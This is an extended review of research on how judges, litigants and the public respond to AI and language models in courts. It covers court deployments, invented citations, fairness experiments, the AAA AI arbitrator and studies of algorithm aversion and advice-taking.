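Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, visited about twenty of the judges and developers in 2024 and has stayed in touch with them. He told 第一财经 that quite a few judges resisted at first because learning a new way of working took effort. Most changed their minds after trying the system and began using it often. Judges who handle small loan disputes remained uninterested because those cases need little reasoning.

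Algorithm aversion in the narrow sense would predict roughly the opposite. But the finding is only one researcher's impression, and judges might hesitate to criticise a project that their own court helped to build. The judges complained mostly about effort and usefulness, much like the Pennsylvania judges who ignored their risk tool.

Liu worries that a model that always writes a well-organised case for the judge's first view may strengthen any mistake or prejudice in that view, and that a judge who no longer writes the reasons loses a chance to notice it. Liu calls this an "echo of bias" and says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm it.

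In California, a judge can receive something closer to a recommendation. Los Angeles County's main trial court is testing Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summaries and help with drafting tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that the judge can still change. The court says it tests the system on civil motions that judges have already decided, although its contract also allows tests on live cases and some criminal motions. Riverside County's court uses the system mostly for research memos and not for tentative rulings.

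The company's chief executive says courts in ten states use the system, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Los Angeles County's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, fears that a tentative ruling written by AI could sway judges before they do their own analysis.

Two Los Angeles judges, speaking anonymously to CalMatters, objected to the possibility that the system might one day help with claims that racial bias had tainted a conviction or sentence. One called the idea outrageous and said that it would dehumanise the process and that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis". This judge seems to fear automation bias in other judges. The second judge would not trust the system even to summarise such a claim. The court says it has not begun using the system for this purpose.

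South Korea may go further. Choi and Oh (2026) report that its Supreme Court adopted a plan for AI in the courts in December 2025, with tasks that include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Improving the sentencing system could mean anything from better statistics to a recommended term for every defendant.

Elsewhere the limits are tighter. Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines in 2026, which *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) summarises. Judges may use AI to correct or translate their own text, do administrative work and find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it for legal reasoning, weighing evidence, deciding outcomes or drafting reasons. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October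 2026) promises a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judges' decisions but does not replace them. The government there also plans to test AI assistants that analyse case material and do legal research for judges in criminal cases, according to Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026).

| Court | Main uses of the model | Who proposes the outcome first |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Summaries, questions for hearings, draft reasons | The judge |
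| Los Angeles | Research, summaries, draft tentative rulings | Sometimes the model |
| Pakistan (JudgeGPT) | Research, editing, drafting | The judge, unless the judge asks |
| Quebec | Correcting and translating the judge's own text | The judge |

Los Angeles therefore offers the best chance to see how judges respond to a proposed outcome. If the court kept each tentative ruling as the model wrote it, researchers could compare that draft with the judge's final order. They would still need some rulings drafted by human attorneys as a baseline, because judges change those too.

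### Refusing because the rules say so

A judge in Quebec who never asks a language model for an outcome is following the guidelines. The judge may think the model would do the job well, or may never have thought about it, so this behavior is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

The same caution applies to staff in the US federal courts. When a judge bans AI in chambers, the law clerks' refusal to use it isn't evidence of what they think of it. The ban is better evidence of the judge's own view, because the judge chose it. But the reason might be confidentiality or doubt about the tool's quality, and only some of those reasons would count as aversion.

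Rules can also reflect the attitudes of the people who write them. One test is whether the rule would apply equally to a human assistant. China's Supreme People's Court has ruled that AI may not decide a case in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. A clerk may not do so either, so the rule is largely about who has the authority to judge, and it would make sense even if the model were always right.

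Quebec's ban on drafting reasons with AI is different. Clerks in many courts help judges write their reasons, so the rule does seem to hold AI to a stricter standard than clerks. The courts might be averse to AI, but they also had practical grounds for the ban. Quebec's judges have no approved, secure AI tool, and the guidelines warn them against giving commercial tools draft judgments and notes on current cases.

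Rules that leave responsibility with the judge can discourage reliance on language models without banning it. According to 第一财经, Chinese judges are accountable for life for the quality of their decisions. This gives them good reason to check a model's draft closely and change anything doubtful, but they would have the same reason to check a clerk's draft. Judges' caution is therefore weaker evidence of their opinion of AI in systems that punish mistakes more severely.

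### How judges react to invented citations

Lawyers, litigants and judges have all put invented citations into court documents. The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of cases of AI mistakes in legal work, and CalMatters counts nearly 90 of them in California's state and federal courts since August 2024. Judges have therefore had many chances to react to the kind of obvious mistake most likely to put them off using a model.

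A lawyer who files an invented citation bears the consequences. In late 2025, one in Los Angeles had to pay a $10,000 fine. Such a penalty enforces the lawyer's duty to check citations, and it would make sense whether the false case came from a chatbot or a careless assistant. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge who imposed it has stopped trusting language models.

Judges have made some of the mistakes themselves. The US Senate has investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over decisions drafted with AI that contained serious factual errors. In Quebec, a newspaper reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision had cited fake cases, and Lee describes the new guidelines as the courts' response. An AI error does seem to have led the Quebec courts to restrict AI, including for tasks that have little to do with citations, such as judging whether a witness is credible.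 That resembles algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, though in an institution rather than a person. But the courts might have reacted just as strongly to a clerk who invented cases.

Pakistan's Supreme Court told judges using JudgeGPT to verify every reference, and the targeted course warned them about invented citations and had them practise catching them. The researchers also showed judges examples of bad answers. Judges who took this course then used JudgeGPT far more than those who took the general one. So learning about a model's errors does not have to discourage judges from using it, at least when they also learn how to catch those errors. The course also taught judges how to get useful results, which may have outweighed any loss of confidence, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

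The problem may be smaller in Shenzhen. Liu says the system hardly ever invents law when it looks up statutes, and that many judges who have used it agree. Chinese judgments do not cite earlier cases in their reasoning, which removes the most common opportunity for inventing law.

Many of the federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey were uneasy about invented citations. The problem had been well known for more than two years by then, yet most respondents had used AI and only a fifth had banned it in chambers. They preferred tools built into familiar research services, perhaps because of this problem, since those tools make it easier to look up a case. Perhaps more judges would use AI if invented cases had never appeared. Hearing about another court's embarrassment also affects a judge less than finding a false case in their own draft.

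None of these studies gave professional judges a language model's recommended sentence and varied whether the judges had seen the model make a mistake. Invented citations would be a convenient mistake to test. Researchers could give judges the same draft ruling, but let only some of them find a false case in an earlier draft. They could tell some judges that a model wrote both drafts and others that a clerk did. They would also need to include errors that are harder to notice, such as a recommended sentence that is six months too long.

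## Do litigants and the public reject decisions made with AI?

A judge who distrusts a language model can usually decide the case without it, but a defendant usually cannot avoid its use. Defendants may instead reject it by saying that the procedure was unfair, choosing a human decision-maker where the rules allow it, disobeying the decision, or appealing.

Researchers have measured how fair people say a procedure is (perceived fairness) in several large experiments. They have studied people's choice of decision-maker much less, and mostly outside the courts. There is almost no evidence on compliance or appeals. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 earlier studies, nearly all from Western democracies. The 14 that compared humans with algorithms had mixed results.

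### A hearing before a robot judge

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked whether Americans think a machine judge is less fair than a human one. In their first experiment, 1,710 people each read one of three stories about a man who loses in court. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he robs a bank, the teller dies of a heart attack, and he gets the 15-year maximum sentence for manslaughter.

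The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether he could understand how the decision was made. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. An understandable decision followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had mattered. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

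On average, people rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.31. The table gives the average rating for each story.

| | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Sentencing | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

The gap looks largest for sentencing, but the differences between the stories could easily be due to chance. The type of case mattered more than whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. Participants thought an algorithm that sent John to prison for 15 years was fairer than a human who refused him a refund, perhaps because he had robbed a bank in the prison story but had done nothing wrong in the refund story.

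The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. The human scored 0.58 points higher than the algorithm, a hearing added 0.29 points, and an understandable decision added 0.30. An algorithm that offers both therefore scores about as well as a human who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

These features can offset the algorithm's disadvantage only if the human procedure lacks them, because they also make human judges seem fairer. In the second experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.36 points for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. Defendants normally get a hearing before a judge sentences them, so a hearing before a machine would not make the machine seem as fair as the judge. Offsetting could help more with small claims that a human would decide on paper.

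Participants read that both the judge and the algorithm could predict John's behaviour very accurately, but they still expected the algorithm to be right less often. In the second experiment, this belief accounted for about 29% of the fairness gap. Doubts about whether the algorithm had considered all the relevant facts accounted for another 27%, and doubts about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%. The feeling that John had less chance to put his case accounted for only 2%.

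If these figures are right, a convincing record of accuracy could remove a good part of the gap. The figures are rough, though, because the researchers did not vary what participants believed. Participants also rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, so some may have called the algorithm inaccurate because they had already decided it was unfair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a similar pattern in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People gave algorithm-based decisions the lowest fairness scores, and differences in perceived accuracy partly explained those scores.

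### A judge who barely looks

Courts that use language models mostly keep a human in charge, an arrangement the robot court experiments did not test. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested it in two experiments with 7,651 participants. The participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or through a hybrid procedure in which a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

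Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, but the hybrid procedure eliminated the difference, even when the human gave the recommendation very little scrutiny. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), which summarizes an earlier presentation of the research, explains that some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about a judge who reviewed it briefly.

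Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, aversion was close to zero when the AI had limited autonomy. In a smaller online experiment, 264 participants rated a decision made by a human and an AI together as about as fair as one made by a human alone. But Chen and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work by Ric Simmons, who found that people were sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. People's reactions may therefore depend on what they learn about the algorithm and how the judge uses it.

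Suppose a defendant learns that a judge considered a model's recommendation of 36 months and imposed 27. On this evidence, most of the public would probably see the procedure as no less fair than ordinary sentencing. It is less certain that the defendant would agree, because participants were evaluating someone else's case.

Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that their result creates a danger of "human-washing". If even a token human review satisfies people, a court can use one to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Suppose every sentence a model recommends is six months too long. In one court, the judge studies each file and corrects the recommendation. In another, the judge spends a minute on each case and approves everything. Defendants in the second court serve the extra six months, but the public may think both courts equally fair.

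People may have good reason to accept a brief review. A judge who glances at a recommendation may still notice that it relies on somebody else's conviction, and defendants have a person to hold responsible. But a glance is unlikely to reveal that the model's recommended sentences are consistently off by six months. If the public does not care how thorough the review is, a busy court gains no public approval by making it more thorough. A court should therefore not treat high fairness ratings as evidence that its judges are catching the model's mistakes.

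### Do people who distrust courts prefer machines?

People who expect a human judge to be prejudiced have a reason to welcome a machine. In 1977, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that law might seem more impartial if computers took over much of judges' work (recounted in Chen et al., 2022). He reasoned that computers would reach the same result whatever a litigant's race or wealth, unless somebody programmed them to be biased.

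The closest test compares racial groups in the United States. According to the Tinbergen Institute summary, Black participants also rated robot courts as less fair than human courts, but the gap was significantly smaller than among White participants. This is consistent with distrust of human judges weakening people's preference for them. It does not show that people who distrust judges would prefer a machine, and race is only a rough guide to distrust of the courts.

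In the published results, the hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Perhaps a human reviewer reassures people only if they trust the reviewer. Some participants may distrust both the judge and the algorithm. One possible reason to distrust the algorithm, described in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, is that researchers have found AI models to be covertly prejudiced against speakers of African American English.

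An average rating could mislead a court that wants to check whether the public accepts its use of AI. White respondents make up most of a representative American sample, so the court could conclude that a judge's review had solved the problem while many Black defendants still thought the procedure less fair.

People's opinion of human decision-makers also varies with the setting. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that participants thought human decisions were less fair in predictive policing than in the other areas studied. People may therefore resist a machine less where they already think humans do the job badly, even if the machine does no better.

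### When the penalty is the participant's own

John Smith's sentence does not affect the participants, so their ratings may not predict well what they would do as defendants. In one laboratory experiment, participants faced a penalty themselves. They played in groups of five for 20 rounds, and the points from one randomly chosen round became real money. In each round, four players received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each point contributed gave all four players half a point. The four therefore earned the most in total if they all contributed everything, but each could earn more by keeping points.

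Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 points had to pay a penalty, and chose whether a computer or the fifth player would impose it. The experiment had three versions:

- **Fixed penalty.** The computer and the human followed the same table. A player who contributed 100 points lost 95.
- **Two possible penalties.** A player who contributed 100 points lost either 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the human was free to choose.
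- **Unknown penalty.** Players knew only that they would lose some points.

People who had broken the rule by a lot preferred the computer when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. They may have preferred it because they expected the human to be harsh, not because they thought the computer fairer. When there were two possible penalties for contributing 100 points, the computer took 122.5 points on average and the human took 95 + 55q, where q is the chance that the human chose the harsher penalty. The computer was therefore the better choice for anyone who thought the human would probably choose the harsher penalty, and a player who had contributed almost nothing had good reason to think so.

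Participants rated humans and computers as similarly fair, except that they thought a mild penalty was fairer when a human had freely chosen it than when a computer had imposed it. They also thought a human's mild penalty was fairer when the human had chosen it than when the table had required it. For harsh penalties, they thought the human's choice was less fair than a penalty the table had required. People seem to credit a person for mercy and blame them for severity only when the person had a choice.

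A recommendation could make a judge's choice more visible by giving the defendant a number to compare the sentence with. A judge who imposes 24 months after a model recommended 36 may look merciful, while one who imposes 36 after the model recommended 24 may look especially harsh. This possibility goes well beyond what the experiment tested, since the computer and the human never worked together and the losses were only a few euros.

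In the experiment, participants broke the rule about 18 percentage points more often when there were two possible penalties than when the penalty was unknown, after adjusting for other differences between them. Average contributions were almost the same, at 159 and 160 points. In both versions, participants decided how much to contribute before choosing between the computer and the human, so we cannot infer from the difference in rule-breaking whether people are less willing to obey a machine.

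### Do litigants care about consistency, or about winning?

The rule-breakers preferred the computer, whose penalties did not depend on what another person thought of them. Consistency does not explain this preference. The human was just as consistent when the penalty was fixed, and the computer was no more consistent than a coin toss when there were two possible penalties.

Starke and colleagues note that scholars of procedural fairness count consistency among the features of a fair procedure. People may also associate consistency with machines. Chen and colleagues (2022) cite work by Helberger and colleagues in which people saw machines as less capricious than humans, though some held this against the machines. But participants in the robot court experiments read about a single case, so they could not see whether similar defendants received similar sentences. Nobody seems to have tested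 whether people would think a model fairer after learning that it gave two similar burglars the same sentence while two judges gave them very different ones.

Consistency probably matters more to some litigants than to others. A construction company with dozens of disputes can plan better if the results are predictable. A defendant with only one case may prefer to take a chance on a lenient judge.

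Winning probably matters a great deal too. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) cites earlier research in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the outcome favoured them, even if the algorithm was obviously biased against a group. John Smith lost in every version of the robot court stories, so we can't tell whether people would have preferred a machine that gave him bail to a judge who refused it. The effect of having a human judge, a gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale, could be small next to the effect of winning.

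### The same errors under two labels

Mok and colleagues came closer to testing algorithm aversion in the narrow sense than the court experiments did, because they showed people the mistakes. They asked 179 online workers to judge ten assessments of whether someone would repay a loan. About half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the assessments, and the rest read that a statistical model had.

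After each assessment, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid. Four of the ten assessments were wrong, each predicting that a reliable borrower would not repay. In one version the mistakes affected two men and two women, while in another all four affected women. Everything else was the same for the analyst and the model.

Participants rated the model's assessments as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the analyst's identical ones. The differences appeared after one mistake and were larger when all the mistakes affected women. People judged an unbiased model about as harshly as a biased analyst.

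This is good evidence that people can judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistakes. But the study is small, and women made up 57% of the participants who saw the model and only 35% of those who saw the analyst, which could matter because the mistakes sometimes affected only women. Each participant saw only one of the two, so nobody compared the model's record with the analyst's or had to choose between them. Unlike sentences, the loans had known outcomes, so participants could see which assessments were wrong.

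### Do people still want a human when they know the error rate?

Researchers can also separate dislike of machines from doubts about their accuracy by telling people how often a system is wrong. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) did this with 1,919 American job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Each participant made eight choices between two hiring systems that might assess them. The descriptions gave the share of qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), who made the decision, and whether applicants had protections such as a right of appeal.

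| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 29 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 29 |
| Applicants can ask a human to review a rejection | 16 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 13 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 13 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 7 |

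Having a human decide therefore mattered about as much as a large cut in errors. These are averages across many choices, so they do not mean that a typical applicant would accept 20 more wrongful rejections in every hundred to have a human decide.

Wang and colleagues found that people valued a right of appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted it only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. People may like being able to appeal for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect. But the descriptions did not say how well the appeals worked, and applicants may have assumed that a bad system would also have bad appeals.

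The preference for a human at a known error rate looks like preference-based aversion, the kind that proof of accuracy does not remove. It may be stronger in court, where more is at stake than in a job application. The evidence is only indirect for courts, because participants made hypothetical choices and read about errors without seeing any. Wang and colleagues also mention a study by Lyons and colleagues in which people refused a loan cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

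No court experiment appears to have shown people the errors or accuracy records of both a judge and a machine. Chen and colleagues (2022) told participants that the human judge and the robot judge were both highly accurate, but gave no accuracy records and showed no mistakes. The fairness gap they found therefore isn't algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, which means losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

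Many participants evidently did not believe that the algorithm was as accurate as the human, so the gap may not even be aversion in the broad sense. They might have changed their minds if they had seen a good record, but the experiments did not show them one. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of public reactions to automating different parts of a judge's work, quotes an argument by Kim and Phillips that a robot would have to earn its legitimacy by showing that it can make fair decisions.

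### An AI arbitrator with no takers

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private proceedings to settle disputes outside court, offers litigants the best-known option of a decision made with AI. In November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that its AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The system summarises the case, the parties check the summary, and the system then proposes an outcome. A human arbitrator reviews the proposal and makes the award final.

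*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the association promises savings of 35–45% in cost and at least 20–25% in time. But by March 2026, four months after its launch, the system had not produced any awards. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found that lawyers were excited about the tool, but many did not want to be the first to try it.

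This may not contradict the experiments in which a human reviewer made people see the procedure as fair, because both parties must agree to use the system. If each side would agree in 30% of disputes, and their decisions were independent, both would agree in only 9%. The true figure could be lower, because once a dispute has begun, one side may distrust anything the other suggests, and a party that expects to lose may not want a quick result.

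Parties can also agree in advance to use the system, but contracts signed before the launch could hardly have named it. Four months is little time for parties to sign a new contract, get into a dispute and have an arbitrator decide it. The lack of awards is therefore weak evidence of how many clients would object to AI. It may be better evidence of caution among their lawyers, who have little to gain from being the first to lose a case this way.

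The American Arbitration Association hopes that people will become less sceptical of AI once they have tried it. It offers a Resolution Simulator, in which one party submits its side of a dispute and receives a non-binding result. Its *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it much more than those who did not. But trusting AI may also lead people to use it, and the association has a product to promote. The survey also covered professionals rather than the people whose disputes they handle.

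### Do people disobey or appeal?

Chen and colleagues (2022) warn that people may be less inclined to obey the law if robot judges administer it. They base this on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. The argument is reasonable, but Chen and colleagues measured only fairness ratings, and no study seems to have tested whether people disobey a ruling because AI helped to make it. A half-point difference in ratings on a seven-point scale may change behaviour very little, especially when the court can seize a person's money or send them to prison.

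There are some signs that losing parties will challenge decisions made with AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. According to Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026), specialists have seen more challenges to awards as the use of AI spreads.

Neither report gives a rate, and even a higher rate would be hard to interpret. A losing party looks for any argument that might overturn the result, and the use of AI supplies a new one. The same party might have been happy with the AI after a win. To find out whether AI itself causes appeals, researchers would have to compare similar decisions made with and without it, in cases where the litigants knew which kind they had received.

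In Pakistan, appeals did not rise where more judges had access to a chatbot, but litigants may not have known whether their judge had used it. The Canadian case raises the same problem, since it is hard to tell how much an arbitrator relied on AI unless the award contains an obvious sign such as an invented citation. A low rate of appeals could therefore mean that litigants accept the use of AI or that they don't know about it.

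## What makes people accept recommendations, and does acceptance improve decisions?

A judge can follow, change or ignore a model's recommendation, but litigants have no say in how much weight it gets. Experiments suggest that people are much more willing to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect when they have the kind of freedom a judge has. Greater acceptance does not guarantee better decisions, because people who accept more recommendations may also accept more bad ones.

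### Letting people adjust the model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who had named algorithm aversion, looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked people to forecast real high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. The researchers told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them more the smaller their errors were.

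Before making 20 forecasts, most participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts and using only their own. The researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose them.

| What people could change | Chose the model, Study 1 (laboratory) | Chose the model, Study 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
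| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Study 1 had 288 participants and Study 2 had 816. Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, yet almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10. People also used only about half of the adjustment they were allowed. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who could not, mainly because more of them used the model, although their adjustments often made its forecasts worse.

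Participants in these two studies knew the model's average error but had not yet used the model. In Study 3, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off those forecasts had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form. People who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who forecast without the model by 24.5.

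Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts, so the results above do not show that adjustment reduces a distrust specific to machines. In a further study with 2,014 people, the forecasts came either from the model or from another person. Being able to adjust them by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the person from 21% to 41%. The two increases were statistically indistinguishable. People seem reluctant to commit to imperfect forecasts they can't change, whether those come from a model or a person.

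The main result also held in a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen and colleagues had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that was off by 80 bicycles on average. 51% of people chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 74% when they could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles.

### A judge can already change everything

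A judge's position is closest to that of another group in Study 1, who saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it however they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for people who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. So they stayed fairly close to the model even with complete freedom, perhaps because its forecast gave them a starting point.

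Judges may therefore make considerable use of recommendations that they would refuse to be bound by, and experiments that force an all-or-nothing choice probably overstate their resistance. But a court would gain little by offering judges more control, because they already have full control.

A court could instead limit departures, for example to three months either side of a recommended 36 months. Limits improved accuracy in the student task, where participants had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that limits may not help when people do have such information. A judge who notices that the recommendation is based on someone else's conviction may need to depart by much more than three months. Limits also had no advantage in the bicycle task, where people who adjusted freely did at least as well as those who could adjust by at most 50.

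Judges may also mind limits more than the participants did. People in Study 3 were about as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones, but US federal judges were happier once their sentencing guidelines became advisory, according to Kahneman. The participants in all these experiments were students or online workers, and none had a judge's legal duty to decide.

### A good record or an improving one

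*Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes earlier research in which information about a system's accuracy significantly increased people's trust in it, but making the system easier to interpret did not reliably do so.

A mediocre record may make people less likely to accept a program's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction. They changed their own in only 7% of cases. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues note in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) that the participants knew the program was right 68% of the time, which may explain why they mostly ignored it. People lose little by largely disregarding a system that is only slightly better than they are.

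A judge also cannot use a language model's overall record to decide which recommendations to reject. It would be more useful to know how often the model applies the wrong statute, how often it overlooks a mitigating fact, and how far its recommended sentences differ from those judges impose. If the model often applied the wrong statute, a judge could check the statute closely and spend less time on tasks the model rarely gets wrong.

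People also respond to signs that a system is improving. Berger et al. (2021), in *Algorithm Aversion and Demonstrating the Ability to Learn*, asked 452 online workers to estimate how many calls a call centre would receive. Some saw an adviser make eight practice estimates and were shown the true number after each. The adviser was described as either an industry expert or software, but the estimates were identical. The table gives the average weight people put on the advice in a final round for money.

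| What people had seen of the adviser | Industry expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 75% |
| Errors that did not shrink | 64% | 40% |
| Errors that shrank | 55% | 64% |

This is unusually direct evidence of algorithm aversion in the narrow sense. Seeing errors reduced the weight on the software from 75% to 40% but did not reduce the weight on the expert. However, the gap between 64% for the expert and 40% for the software was only marginally significant, so its size is uncertain.

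The aversion disappeared when the software improved, even though its average error over the eight rounds was 6.3%, compared with 5.5% for the software that did not improve. By the last round, both had almost the same error. People may have expected the improvement to continue. That is sometimes sensible, but a court could also persuade judges to accept a model that is still not good enough by showing them its progress.

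Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, found a similar pattern in people's stated opinions. They showed 195 people in the UK graphs of a candidate's performance in sales, logistics, law or tattoo design, and asked whether they would recommend the candidate, which was either a person or an AI. Participants preferred the person when performance was steady, but not when it had improved to the same level. People may therefore give less credit to a system that performs consistently well than to one that started badly and improved.

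### Do reasons help?

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could see how it worked. Some participants saw charts showing how the weather, the time of day and other factors affected its predictions. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no charts. The difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

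Explanations can also fail to improve professionals' decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists who diagnosed skin cancer with an AI's help. The dermatologists were no more accurate when the AI explained its diagnosis than when it gave the diagnosis alone.

Unlike a chart about bicycles, the reasons in a draft ruling concern the case at hand, and a judge can check many of them against the file. They may help most with errors the file can reveal, such as a wrong date. They will help less if the model confidently applies a rule that used to be correct. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI products on 60 problems in Indian contract law, including some on recent changes to the statute. ChatGPT gave confident wrong answers to 6.7% of the problems, Perplexity to 15% and Meta AI to 31.7%. Meta AI often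 applied the old law while rating its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A judge who does not know about the change would have no reason to doubt such an answer.

Software can also help readers find the relevant facts without recommending an outcome. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 US law students three legal complaints and asked them questions about each. Some students saw AI highlighting in the text, some a one-sentence AI summary, some both and some neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to 16, while the summary alone saved no time.

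The students answered about 85–88% of the factual questions correctly whichever help they had. They also gave similar answers when asked whether the plaintiff should win, so the AI did not seem to sway their judgement. But Nielsen and colleagues considered 100 complaints and used only ones from the 58 for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary good enough to publish. The experiment therefore shows that good assistance can save time without distorting judgement, but it does not show what would happen with a misleading summary.

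### When the advice is wrong

Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice in two simulations of judging. In the first, 150 people in Spain each considered three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They also saw an assessment from a fictitious AI system, which agreed with the witnesses in two cases and contradicted them in one.

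Half the participants rated the defendant's probable guilt as high, medium or low, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The other half confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own rating. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who had not yet seen its assessment gave the rating that the witnesses supported, compared with 37% of those who had.

Asking people for their own view first therefore kept that view independent of the AI, but did not reliably protect their final decision from the AI's error. After seeing the wrong assessment, only 43% of the people who had judged first ended up with the correct rating, compared with 34% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group simply agreed with the AI. Many chose "medium", which suggests that the error made them unsure.

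In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not seen the AI's assessment and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The order again made no difference to the decisions people made when they could see the AI's assessment. About 30% of each group judged all three misleading cases correctly.

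It is reasonable to become less certain when a usually reliable adviser disagrees. People who give an adviser some weight will do worse when the adviser is wrong, but they normally accept this because good advice helps at other times. In the second experiment, though, correct advice did not measurably improve people's judgements, probably because the witnesses had already made the answer obvious.

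The participants were laypeople. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which professionals behaved much like laypeople, but the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study gave advice much less weight than laypeople did. If judges do the same, they might be better at resisting wrong assessments but also benefit less from correct ones.

Other experiments give more support to having people judge before they see a recommendation. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which participants estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then made another. If judges recorded a provisional sentence first, researchers could also see how far the recommendation changed it.

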